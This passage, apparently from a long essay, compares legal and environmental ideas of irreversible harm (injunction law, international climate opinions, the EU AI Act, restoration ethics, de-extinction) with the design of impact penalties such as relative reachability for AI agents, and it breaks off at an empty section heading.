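A lawsuit over a dam or an oil lease can take years, and the project may be finished before the judge rules. The people who sued therefore often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop work until the case is over. To get one in an American federal court, they have to show that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm.

Traditionally, harm is irreparable if money cannot adequately make up for it, which is close to Sunstein's idea of the irreplaceable. The test also resembles reachability. The judge compares the plaintiff's current position with the positions that the court could restore at the end of the trial, using the remedies the law allows. If none of them is good enough by the plaintiff's values, the harm is irreparable.

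The leading environmental case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amoco Production Co. v. Village of Gambell* (1987). Alaska Native villages sought an injunction to stop oil companies from exploring offshore, arguing that the government had ignored a law protecting traditional hunting and fishing. The appeals court granted it, presuming that damage is irreparable whenever an agency fails to evaluate a project's environmental impact thoroughly. The Supreme Court rejected this presumption. It accepted that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it, so an injunction will usually be right if the injury is sufficiently likely. But it thought that exploration was unlikely to harm the villages' hunting and fishing.

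The oil companies also stood to lose about $70 million, which they had committed to exploring that summer and could not have recovered if the court had stopped them. One appeals court opinion in *Village of Gambell v. Hodel* called this permanent loss "substantial irreparable harm". No court could make anyone pay the money back, so its loss counted as irreparable, like the loss of a way of life, even though money can usually be replaced. The judges faced possible irreversible losses on both sides, much like Sunstein's regulators, and had to compare how likely and how large each one was.

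Two appeals courts then drew different lessons from *Amoco* within five months of each other. The first case was about a plan to build a cargo port on an island in Maine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), the court held that an agency puts the environment at risk when it authorises a project without properly considering the effects, because the project then becomes harder to stop. A judge should count that risk as potentially irreparable. On this reasoning, the harm is the loss of an open choice, which can occur when officials sign a contract, long before construction begins.

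The second case concerned dumping dredged mud in Long Island Sound. Environmental Law Reporter's *Town of Huntington v. Marsh* (1989) reports that the agency's environmental statement was inadequate, but that this alone did not justify an injunction. The plaintiffs also had to show that the dumping had upset the site's natural balance beyond repair, or threatened to. The first court relied on something close to the option argument, so a plaintiff who could prove only that the project was gathering momentum might have won there and lost in the second court.

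In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court made injunctions harder to get by requiring plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Environmental groups had argued that the Navy's sonar training off southern California would harm whales and other marine mammals, and lower courts had restricted the training. The Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, adding that even if the groups had shown that irreparable harm was likely, the public interest in a well-trained Navy outweighed it.

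The American rule on injunctions is nearly the reverse of the precautionary principle. Under Rio Principle 15, a government may not use a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. In an American court, if nobody knows whether sonar will injure whales, that uncertainty counts against the people seeking an injunction to protect them. American judges do not treat irreversibility as a reason to act on weaker evidence. One reason is that an injunction also harms someone, often before a judge has decided who is right.

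Whether "irreparable" has a clear meaning is disputed. Boudreaux's *The Incoherent Law of Environmental Injunctions* (2025) criticises the test for permanent injunctions, which courts issue after finding that someone broke the law. The Supreme Court set out that test in a patent case, *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), and made irreparable injury a separate requirement from the inadequacy of money. Boudreaux argues that this separated the phrase from the old principle that gave it meaning, so judges now struggle to say what it adds. His complaint is fair, because if money would not make up for the loss of a marsh, it's hard to see what else a plaintiff must prove to show that the loss is irreparable.

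### A ban and a sliding scale

In 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets human rights treaties for the Americas, came close to an absolute rule against irreversible harm. Chile and Colombia had asked it what governments must do about climate change. The court's official summary, *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), describes a "peremptory prohibition against causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment". A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule of international law that no state may set aside, even by treaty, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. According to Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), no international court had previously given this status explicitly to the obligation not to create irreversible damage to the climate.

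The Court starts from the rights that international law already protects absolutely. People can exercise those rights only on a habitable planet, which depends on a certain balance among its ecosystems. If states were free to destroy that balance permanently, the rights would be worth nothing in practice, so the Court reasons that the ban on destroying it must also be absolute. The Court relies on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts interpret legal rules so that the rules can achieve their purpose.

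Nearly everything else people value depends on the ecosystem, so the Court does not need to claim, as people do about a father's letters or a wild river, that it is irreplaceable for its own sake. The better defence of attainable utility, with its example of the burned-down house, has the same form. Both arguments are persuasive when damage is so general that people with very different values would all be worse off, but they would give no reason to protect a species of beetle whose extinction upset nothing else.

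The ban also covers only irreversible damage that is massive and affects the balance that makes life on the planet possible. The summary gives no figure for "massive" and no time limit for "irreversible", so it would give a government little help in deciding whether its next coal mine fell under the ban. The Court can make the ban absolute partly because it leaves the ban's scope so open.

The ruling also has limited authority. Three of the seven judges wrote partly dissenting opinions, and I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* notes that the Court was not unanimous on some of its most ambitious points. Even Stop Ecocide, a campaign group that welcomed the decision, acknowledges in *Inter-American Court of Human Rights* that the Court's advisory opinions are not binding under the American Convention on Human Rights.

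In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, said that the central duty under customary law is to prevent *significant* harm to the environment, so damage need not be permanent to count. States must act with due diligence, which means taking the care that can reasonably be expected of them. The care required depends on the probability and seriousness of the harm taken together, the scientific evidence, the technology available and the state's wealth. Richer states must do more, as must states with clearer evidence of grave danger.

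In a passage on precaution quoted by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, the Court concludes that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". The judges took this conclusion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, and agreed with the tribunal that a precautionary approach is an integral part of due diligence. A commentary from the University of Auckland praises the opinion for embracing the precautionary principle "with thoroughness and care".

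"Plausible indications" is a much lower standard of evidence than the likely harm that *Winter* requires. The same threat to whales could oblige a state to take precautions under international law without justifying an injunction in an American court. That international duty requires the state to take the risk seriously, but does not fix how much it must spend or what it must give up.

### How the EU AI Act settles the question

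The European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on AI systems in "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already on it. The text published by the Council of the EU contains eleven criteria for assessing that risk, including how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome of the AI system, taking into account the technical means of doing so.

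The first part of the sentence could be the structural view written into law, since an engineer could examine the system and report whether it has a working undo function. But the sentence ends with a special rule for outcomes that harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which officials may not treat as easy to correct or reverse. Lawyers call this a deeming clause, because it requires officials to treat something as true whether or not it is.

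If a robot arm bruises a worker's hand and the bruise is gone in a week, an engineer would call the outcome reversible. Regardless of the engineer's findings, the clause bars officials from calling it easily reversible, because it affected the worker's health. If another AI system wipes a company's only copy of its product designs and no one can recover them, an engineer would call the deletion irreversible. The clause does not apply to that case, because the loss harmed nobody's health, safety or fundamental rights.

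Without the deeming clause, a company could argue that a wrongful arrest is easily reversible because the police can release the suspect the next morning. But she has still spent a night in a cell, and most people would say that no apology restores that night. European legislators understandably wanted to prevent such arguments, and the clause does so by fixing how the outcome must be described when deciding whether it can be undone. It puts into law their judgment that certain things matter too much for anyone to call their loss easily reversible.

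The clause also gives the technical test little effect. The Commission applies the eleven criteria only to assess how great a risk a use poses to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the clause treats any outcome that harms these as not easily reversible. The reversibility criterion can therefore hardly distinguish one candidate for the list from another. How long an injury lasts could still affect the decision, but only under another criterion, such as the one on the extent and intensity of the harm.

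The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment changed Article 6 but not Article 7.

### Legal rules and a numerical penalty

An impact penalty works differently from all of these rules because the agent only weighs the task reward against β times the loss. As an invented example, let the permanent loss from a project range from 0 to 1, and let β be 50. Suppose the law imposes a precautionary duty starting at a loss of 0.4 and an absolute ban starting at 0.9. The only alternative to the project is to do nothing, which is worth 0.

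| Rule | Loss of 0.1 | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, project worth 30 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Stops |
| Penalty, project worth 300 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Precautionary threshold | No special duty | Proportionate precautions | Proportionate precautions |
| Absolute ban | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden at any price |

With the penalty, a large enough benefit can justify any loss. A designer could prevent this by making β very large, but β applies to small losses too. To stop the project worth 300 when the loss is 1, β has to be above 300, which also blocks a project worth 30 with a loss of only 0.1. A legal ban avoids this problem because it covers only a small class of cases and leaves the rest to other rules. The designer could copy it by adding a separate rule for massive losses, but would then have to define "massive", which the Inter-American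 Court has not yet done.

Harm just below a threshold triggers no duty, so a developer might avoid the duty by dividing a project that would cause a loss of 0.5 into five projects that would each cause a loss of 0.1. Preston therefore included the cumulative effects of repeated decisions among the threats that officials should consider, and the International Court of Justice also requires states to assess the cumulative effects of their acts. A penalty that adds up the losses does not need such a rule, because the total is the same whether or not the project is divided.

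Relative reachability, however, does not simply add them up. If there are ten ancient trees and nobody can grow another, each tree the agent fells adds less to the penalty than the one before, as with the vases. A court that considered cumulative effects would probably protect the last tree most strictly. The measure does better with ten colonies of a plant that can reseed one another. As long as one colony survives, the other nine can return, so the undiscounted loss stays at zero until the agent destroys the last one, when it jumps to almost 1. The formula then matches the importance that conservation law attaches to extinction, even though nobody told the agent that extinction is bad.

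Judges' balancing in injunction cases most resembles the penalty, since in both a large benefit can outweigh an irreversible harm. But a designer chooses β before the agent starts work and applies it to everything the agent might break. The judges in *Winter* decided how much the whales and the Navy's training mattered after hearing from both sides, and had to give reasons that others could criticise. Deciding this way takes a lot of time, and another judge might have weighed the same interests differently.

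The penalty and the *Winter* test also treat probability differently. With β at 50, a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 1 reduces the agent's expected score by 5 points, and a 60 per cent chance reduces it by 30. Under *Winter*, a 10 per cent chance would probably not be enough for an injunction, however terrible the loss, while a 60 per cent chance would at least get the plaintiffs to the stage where the judge weighs the harms. The penalty is more cautious here, and for a catastrophe it is surely right to count the smaller chance. A ban would be too strict, because almost any action has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, and an agent that had to avoid every such chance could do almost nothing. International courts deal with this by requiring states to be diligent rather than to guarantee success, but somebody then has to judge how much diligence is enough.

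## When something restored counts as the same thing

A developer facing a rule against irreversible damage can promise to put everything back afterwards. If the developer can keep that promise, the damage is reversible. But two people can agree on every physical detail of the restoration and still disagree about whether it keeps the promise, because one thinks a replanted forest is the old forest and the other doesn't. They may also disagree about how long a wait is acceptable and how much anyone should pay.

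### Dunes with a mine underneath

*Faking Nature* (Robert Elliot, 1982) starts from such a promise. A mining company wants to strip and dig up a stretch of coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium mineral. It accepts that the dunes are valuable in themselves, but says any loss would be temporary because it would restore them afterwards. Elliot, a philosopher, uses the term "restoration thesis" for the claim that someone who destroys a valuable thing can make up for it by later creating something of equal value. He notes that such promises had been much more effective at defeating protests than at repairing land.

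In a footnote he adds that full restoration is impossible here, because the company will not put the minerals back. Few people would count the missing rutile as a flaw in the restored dunes, so even strict conservationists ignore some differences between the old dunes and the new ones.

Elliot grants, for the sake of argument, that the company could restore the place so perfectly that nobody could detect it. He still thinks something would be missing, because people value wild places partly for having come about without human help. He compares this to how people value original works of art. If the local council has to lay a sewer where a fragile sculpture stands in someone's garden, and offers an exact replica, the owner will not feel fully compensated. Someone who is given what he believes is a Vermeer will also be disappointed to learn that it is a perfect copy of a destroyed one. Elliot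 thinks the loss is real even if nobody notices it, as when a thief secretly swaps the real painting for a copy.

An engineer might object that two landscapes alike in every detail must be equally valuable. Elliot replies that this assumes only a thing's present features count towards its value, which is the point in dispute. He asks the reader to imagine treasuring a delicate carving and then learning that the carver used the bone of a person killed for the purpose. The object has not changed, but few people would still treasure it.

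Another objection is that wilderness is already an artefact, because it now survives only inside national parks, which people create and police. Elliot replies that what matters is an unbroken causal link with the past, which bulldozing the land breaks but creating a park around it does not.

Elliot's argument would be an extremely strict test of reversibility. He thinks that even a forest that grows back by itself after strip mining lacks the right continuity with the one before it. Nobody can repair a break in a place's history, so every serious disturbance of a wild place would be irreversible. Elliot does not use the argument this way. He allows that a restoration can succeed in most other respects, that the lost value may be one among many and may be outweighed, and that a restored forest is worth far more than none.

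### Repairing a damaged painting

Andrew Light, in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, replies that forgery is the wrong comparison for most restoration. He separates malicious restorations, which serve as an excuse for destroying something, from benevolent ones, which remedy damage already done and are more like mending a picture. In his example, a road accident damages the middle panel of a great three-panel painting, and a skilled restorer repairs it. The panel still connects the other two, and Light holds that the value belongs to the whole painting. In the same way, a replanted strip of land may let animals cross between two untouched wildernesses.

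After a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* in 1972, the Vatican's restorers reattached what fragments they could and filled the gaps from a plaster cast. The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued that replacing lost originals with new material in this way does not preserve the original's value. Light agrees, and he concedes that most ecological restoration also adds new material. The clearest exceptions are cleaning up pollution and similar work, such as removing introduced plants so that native ones can return.

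Light accepts much of Elliot's argument about origins, but his more useful point is about scale. A repaired panel may not be the same panel, though the painting is still the same painting, and a forest with one replanted hectare may still be the same forest. Someone has to choose whether to ask about the hectare or the forest. In a later and fuller version, *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (2009), Light asks why, if a restored stand of ash trees is merely a fake, we shouldn't fell it and plant another fake. This is hard to answer for anyone who recognises only originals and copies. Most people would think the older restoration had become worth keeping, and Light reports that Elliot came to accept that a restoration can gain value with time.

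Light's distinction between motives is relevant to whether the prospect of repair can justify damaging a place. It doesn't help anyone decide whether the place has been restored, because a mining company and a charity could plant the same trees in the same places.

### Three white wolves

On 7 April 2025 Colossal Biosciences, a Texas biotechnology company, announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large carnivore that died out in the Americas about 12,000 years ago. Taken literally, the claim would mean that even extinction is reversible.

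The company's scientists read dire wolf DNA from fossils and edited cells from grey wolf blood to match some of it. They put the edited DNA into grey wolf eggs and implanted the embryos in a domestic dog. According to Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, they made 20 edits to 14 genes, which affect traits such as hair colour and body size. Scientific American's *The Dire Wolf Hoopla Hides the Real Story* says 15 of the variants actually belonged to dire wolves. A geneticist quoted by Live Science said that two genomes that are 99.5 per cent identical still differ in more than 12 million places. If each of the 20 edits removed one difference, the company removed about one in 600,000 of the differences.

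Whether the result is a dire wolf depends partly on how species are defined. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, said the company used the name because the animals look like dire wolves. This relies on the morphological concept of a species, which groups animals by appearance. Most scientists instead define a species as a group of animals that can breed together and have fertile young. Nobody can apply that test here because no original dire wolves survive. Shapiro also said that an exact copy of an extinct species is impossible and that the animals are "grey wolves with 20 edits". The company nevertheless repeated that it had brought back the dire wolf, adding that species are "ultimately a human construct".

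The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's experts on wild dogs, concluded in *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025) that the three animals are neither dire wolves nor even proxies. A proxy is a stand-in that could benefit conservation in an extinct species' place. The group saw no evidence that the animals look different from grey wolves and similar to dire wolves, whose appearance and behaviour are poorly known. The mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves preyed on are gone, and grey wolves now fill the dire wolves' ecological role. In *IUCN SSC Alignment*, Colossal defends its "proxy dire wolves" mainly as a way to develop techniques that could help living species, a more modest aim than reversing an extinction.

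Colossal is right that people draw the boundaries between species, but that doesn't make every boundary adequate. A lookalike might satisfy a zoo visitor, but an ecologist wants to know what the animal eats and how it behaves in a pack. A company that relies on appearance also needs good evidence of how dire wolves looked. The zoologist who had chaired the IUCN's working group on such projects told the Science Media Centre that extinction is still permanent for now.

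Some American officials drew the opposite lesson from the dire wolf announcement. Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, whose department administers much of the Endangered Species Act, responded with a post crediting "innovation—not regulation" for American greatness, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump administration cites dire wolf revival as reason to forgo endangered species*. He complained that species enter the endangered list and never leave. Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes* reports that he also wrote that the technology could help create a future in which "populations are never at risk". Two days later he told his staff to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". On the day of the announcement, Salon (2025) reports, the department had proposed dropping the word "harm" from the Act's definition of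 what people may not do to an endangered species. Employees feared that this would make it easier to destroy habitats.

Burgum's reasoning resembles the option argument. If extinction were cheap to reverse, there would be much less reason to spend money preventing it. But his premise is false, because an edited grey wolf is not the restored species. The Canid Specialist Group warned of this effect, saying that talk of reversing extinction would make protecting living species seem less urgent.

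Official policy has since been more mixed. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation of Imperiled Species* (June 2026) described an agreement with Colossal, which commits no federal money, to freeze living tissue and cell lines from endangered species. Freezing cells while a species is still alive is a sensible precaution because it would give scientists far more to work from than fossils if they later wanted to restore the species.

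A month later the department changed its rules on critical habitat. Officials can now leave an area out of a species' protected habitat if doing so will not cause the species to die out, according to *Trump Administration Finalizes Endangered Species Act Regulation Reform* (2026). The announcement does not mention de-extinction, so there is no reason to think the wolves prompted the change. But such a rule would protect species much less if officials accepted a lookalike as the species, because almost no loss of habitat would then count as causing an extinction.

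### A replacement for the vase

The same problem arises when a household robot breaks a vase that a shop can replace. Suppose the shop sells an identical one, fetching it takes ten steps, and each step multiplies reachability by 0.99. A model that records only whether a whole vase stands on the shelf has two states. After the vase breaks, "whole vase on the shelf" still has a reachability of about 0.90. Relative reachability gives a loss of about 0.05 compared with a baseline in which nothing broke.

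Now suppose the model also records which vase it is. There are three states: the original on the shelf, the original in pieces, and the replacement on the shelf. Once the original breaks, the robot can never return to the first state, and the loss is one third, about seven times as large as in the earlier model. The accident and the shop are the same in both models, and the only difference is that the designer has added a label to tell the vases apart.

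Labelling everything would be no better. If every battery has its own identity, the robot makes an irreversible change whenever it replaces a flat one. Pols and Romijn's definition of irreversibility depends on what people consider substitutable. For example, someone who values the Eiffel Tower for itself would not accept a rebuilt one. They also distinguish a substitute from compensation. A loaf of bread might compensate a person for a lost glass of water, but it is not a substitute because she can't drink it.

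Elliot's argument creates a further difficulty for the model, because a state describes the world at one moment and a perfect replica differs from the original only in its past. The robot can tell the two apart only if the designer writes part of that past into the state, for example by labeling the vase that the owner's grandmother bought. Writing in the whole past would cause the same problem as including the clock, because history never repeats and so no earlier state could be reached again. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of an object's history matter, and learning how vases break doesn't help with that decision.

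Reachability also gives the robot credit for repairs it never makes. The formula uses the fastest route back to the earlier state, whether or not the robot will take it. With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs a small penalty when it breaks the replaceable vase. After that it has no reason to visit the shop, just as the agent in the earlier example had no reason to close the door behind it. It is as if a mining company could get its permit by showing that it was able to restore the dunes, and then leave a pit. Light's objection to malicious restoration is close to this. Comparing with the starting state instead avoids the problem in the two-state model, since the penalty continues until the robot replaces the vase, but it brings back the problem of interference.

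### How soon it has to come back

Time limits cause similar trouble in environmental science. Buhr and colleagues read the full text of 996 articles published up to 2023 and found 91 that rely on the concept of irreversibility or reversibility. Most of the 91 don't define it. Time scales of decades, centuries or millennia appeared in 54.9 per cent, while 18.7 per cent gave no time scale or an unclear one, and others used loose phrases such as "on human timescales". Climate scientists tended to be more precise than ecologists. The reviewers excluded work on combined social and ecological systems, so the percentages describe only part of the field.

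Buhr and colleagues found two senses of "irreversible". In the relative sense, a change is irreversible on a time scale that matters to people, though it may reverse later. In the categorical or terminal sense, no return is possible, as with extinction. A melted ice sheet might grow back over many thousands of years, so its loss is irreversible for everyone now alive but reversible on a geological time scale. They mention de-extinction as a complication, because whether a seemingly terminal change can be reversed may depend on what people want and what their technology can do.

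The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses the relative sense. Its latest glossary, as Buhr and colleagues quote it, calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if recovery through natural processes takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". The previous edition compared the recovery time with the time the system took to reach the disturbed state, and gave the time scale of interest as centuries to millennia. If a forest burns down in a day and grows back in 50 years, its loss looks irreversible by the older comparison, because it recovers far more slowly than it burned, but is reversible by the newer wording if the time scale of interest is a century.

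Both versions of the IPCC's definition count only natural recovery. A broken vase never mends itself, so its loss is irreversible under that definition even if someone could glue it back together. Reachability counts any recovery the agent can achieve, whether by acting or by waiting for natural recovery. The IPCC's choice makes sense for a body that wants to know what happens if nobody finds a remedy, while reachability makes sense for a robot that can make repairs.

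The discount in reachability serves much the same purpose as the time scale of interest, but it gradually reduces the value of a recovery the longer it takes, instead of setting a cutoff. The table shows the reachability of a state that the agent is certain to reach after a given number of steps.

| Steps to recover | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
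| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a discount of 0.99, a state 100 steps away keeps about 0.37 of its reachability and a state 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.00004, so the agent treats a recovery that takes 1,000 steps almost exactly like no recovery at all. With no discount, it treats a recovery that takes 1,000 steps, or a billion, exactly like an immediate one. An undiscounted measure therefore detects only what the review calls terminal changes, while a discounted measure barely distinguishes them from changes that are slow to reverse. A designer who wants to tell the two apart needs both measures.

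These numbers can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step is. If a step is a year, a discount of 0.99 gives a forest that needs a century to recover a reachability of 0.37, which seems reasonable. If a step is a second, the same discount would make a robot that must wait 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, for a glued vase to dry treat the mended vase as practically out of reach. For a robot with one-second steps to give half weight to a recovery a hundred years away, the designer would have to set the discount at about 0.9999999998. A designer who gives that robot a discount of 0.99 because it is a common setting has chosen a time scale of a minute or two, perhaps without noticing.

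### What a repair may cost

Justice Preston's list in the phone mast case includes expense as well as time. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an article about strategy for charities and social movements, uses cost alone and defines a decision's reversibility as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back. A change that costs $100 to undo is ten times as reversible as one that costs $1,000. If going back is impossible, the article treats the cost as infinite, so the reversibility is 0.

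The direct cost of reversing a change excludes what people give up by reversing it. In the article's example of returning a developed Sequoia National Park to its undeveloped state, the direct cost includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to move. The example also assumes an answer to Elliot's objection, because it treats replanting as a way to return the park to its earlier state. Replanted sequoias are saplings, and someone who valued the ancient trees would put the cost of getting them back at infinity.

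Relative reachability depends on how many steps a repair takes, not on its price. If a robot can order a $10,000 replacement with a single click, and a courier delivers it before the next step, the damage counts as almost fully reversible. A designer could add the owner's bank balance to the state, but then the repair itself becomes an irreversible change unless the robot can earn the money back. Another option is to let the robot use only repairs below a fixed price, but whether $10,000 is an acceptable price depends on the owner's wealth.

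How much people will pay to restore something also depends on how much they want it back. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who describe some changes as "too costly to reverse", and others who observe that reversibility often depends on costs and public support. A city might spend $50 million to restore a famous lake but refuse to spend $1 million on an obscure one with the same algae. If officials then call the obscure lake's decline irreversible, their finding partly reflects how little people wanted the lake restored. Using that finding to decide how much the lake matters would be circular.

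### How rough the limits can be

People don't have to agree on an exact time limit. Suppose a robot could wear a path in a lawn, which recovers in months, fell an 80-year-old tree, clear a forest that took 600 years to grow, or uproot the last plant of a species. With a limit of 50 years, the last three changes are irreversible. With a limit of 200 years, only the loss of the forest and the species is irreversible, and with a limit of 1,000 years, only the loss of the species is. The damage to the lawn is reversible and the loss of the species irreversible under all three limits, so a rough limit is good enough for those cases. It is probably also good enough for most household accidents, where things either recover within weeks or never do.

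The tree and the forest are harder cases, and much of environmental policy deals with ones like them. Buhr and colleagues report that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a political time horizon of under 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. We can't determine by measurement which horizon is right. Buhr and colleagues think citizens should debate the choice democratically, since anyone who looks only at geological time can treat almost any loss as temporary.

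Some questions of sameness need less judgment than the vase suggests. In the review, Schwinger and colleagues (2022) define reversibility for a world that emits too much carbon dioxide and later removes it from the air. They count an aspect of the climate as reversible if it ends up within the range in which it would have varied without the excess. The climate's natural variation sets the tolerance, so nobody has to judge how much a tenth of a degree matters, though scientists still have to choose which aspects to check. The method can't help where people care about origins, because a copy of the Vermeer is well within the range in which paintings vary but is still not the original.

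Elliot advised environmentalists to argue first that restoration projects don't work, because that objection appeals to people with different values. The advice fits the dire wolf fairly well, since people who define a species by its genes, its ancestry or its role in nature can all conclude that the dire wolf has not come back, without settling which definition is best.

People would find it harder to agree about a frog species that died out next year if frozen living cells, a complete genome and an unspoiled pond remained. If scientists cloned the frog and it bred in the pond, someone who wanted the pond to have its frogs would say that the scientists had undone the extinction. Someone who shared John Muir's love of places untouched by humans would say that the new frogs were a human creation. Legislators who wanted to protect frogs from irreversible loss would have to decide which of these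 views the law should follow.

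## Whether every lost possibility counts equally

Relative reachability gives the same weight to every state on the designer's list, so a state with frogs in the pond counts as much as one with a chair an inch further to the left. This might seem a fair way to start for someone who has no idea what people value, because it seems to avoid judging which states matter more. But the designer still has to choose the list, and the contents of the same room can be listed in many ways.

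### One broken vase, four models

The earlier example of the vase in nine colours generalises to a model with m states in which the vase is whole and n in which it is broken. The robot can move freely within each group of states, and it can break the vase but not mend it. It can reach all m + n states before the vase breaks and only n afterwards, so without discounting the loss is m/(m + n).

| What the model records | Whole states | Broken states | Loss |
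|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether the vase is whole | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nine positions for the whole vase | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Nine arrangements of the shards | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Nine of each | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

A designer who adds detail to only one side can push the loss arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, perhaps without meaning to. Detail that applies equally to both sides doesn't change the loss. If the model also records ten positions of a lamp, there are ten times as many states both before and after the accident, so the share lost stays the same.

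Uneven detail also changes how objects compare with one another. Suppose the room also contains a mug, which the model records only as whole or broken. If the vase has nine positions, the penalty is 0.9 for breaking the vase and 0.5 for breaking the mug, so a robot that has to knock over one of them will knock over the mug. If the designer had given the nine positions to the mug instead, the robot would knock over the vase. Changing the penalty weight β would not help, just as it didn't with the two buckets.

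### Looking for a description that nobody chose

The dynamics determine which states lead to which only after somebody has defined the states. Suppose each arrangement of atoms counts as a separate state. The atoms of a vase can be arranged in vastly more ways as fragments than as a vase. If the robot could reach most of those fragment arrangements, breaking the vase would remove almost none of the states it can reach, so the measure would understate the damage to the vase's owner.

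A more promising idea is to group states that the robot can move back and forth between, and to count each group once. The nine positions then form one group and the nine arrangements of shards form another, so the loss is 0.5 in every row of the table. This method uses only the dynamics, but it fails when irreversible change comes in degrees. A burnt candle does not grow back, so each length is its own group. If the model records the length of a 20-centimetre candle to the nearest centimetre, there are 21 groups, and burning the whole candle loses 20/21 of them, or about 0.95. If the model records only whether any candle is left, the loss is 0.5. With the finer record, a robot that had to choose would smash the vase rather than let the candle burn out.

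The best reply is that a real robot's sensors, and perhaps a model of the world it has learned from them, limit the descriptions available to it. If its camera cannot resolve specks of dust, the description leaves dust out without anyone having to decide how much dust matters. The resulting description is also reproducible, and nobody has adjusted it to favour vases.

But an engineer chose the camera, usually to suit the task. If she replaces it with a sharper one, the robot can tell more states apart and the penalties change, even though nothing in the house has changed. Ordinary sensors also can't detect some differences that people care about, as with the widow's bath water.

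A program that learns to compress sensor readings into a smaller set of states needs a rule for what to keep. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn separate policies for reaching "distinct" states and measure reachability over those, which leaves open how different two states must be to count as distinct. If the program keeps whatever helps to predict the task reward, it will leave out the vase, which doesn't affect that reward. If it keeps whatever helps to predict the next camera image, it may devote more states to the television than to a letter lying beside it. A designer can choose such a rule once, without listing the things people value, so it requires far less knowledge of values than a full account would. But the rule still affects what the robot protects, and the environment's dynamics give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

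### Measuring freedom by counting

Economists had met the same difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus, or sets of available options, by how much freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, whatever the option is.
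- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds harmless, but if the ranking is transitive, together they imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this a "naive principle".

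For the proof, suppose that Jill, a graduate used as an example in Foster's (2010) *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, is choosing a career. By the first axiom, a menu with only teaching offers as much freedom as a menu with only engineering. Adding nursing to both preserves the tie, so teaching and nursing together offer as much freedom as engineering and nursing. Exchanging one career at a time in this way shows that any two menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, teaching and nursing together offer more freedom than teaching alone. Adding law to both shows that a menu of three offers more freedom than a menu of two, and the same step works for every larger size.

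Foster tested how much the result depends on each axiom. If an extra option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only possible rankings are counting and a trivial one in which all menus tie. If removing an option that two menus share may change their ranking, another possibility is to count up to some limit, beyond which further options add nothing. He concluded that the result depends mostly on the first axiom, because it makes the options indistinguishable. In his view, the complaint that counting ignores quality is weak if there is no information about quality, but strong if somebody could ask Jill what she wants.

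Relative reachability also treats every lost state as equally important, since it gives each state the weight 1/|S|. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its environment that depends on how many states the agent can reliably reach. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment may stay the same, because it has lost some states and gained others. Relative reachability avoids this fault of counting because it still registers the loss.

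Without the first axiom, one could rank menus by inclusion, so that a menu offers at least as much freedom as any menu it contains. Inclusion works surprisingly well for the vase. In all four models in the table, a robot that breaks the vase loses some reachable states and gains none, so breaking it counts as a loss under any description that distinguishes whole vases from broken ones. But inclusion cannot compare breaking the vase with breaking the mug, because each leaves some states within reach that the other does not. Nor does it give a number that a designer could weigh against a minute's delay. Foster describes inclusion as severely incomplete and counting as profoundly arbitrary. A designer who needs a number has to add something to the facts about what the robot can reach.

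That addition may be a belief about preferences. Foster discusses people who don't yet know which preferences they will have when they choose. For them, one menu ranks at least as high as another if it is at least as good under every preference they might have. If they might have any preference at all, the ranking reduces to inclusion. Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists behind the redwood forest example, extended this approach by giving each possible preference a probability. His version can reduce to counting when every order of preference is equally likely, so equal weights can again express a belief about what people will want.

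### Traffic lights and places of worship

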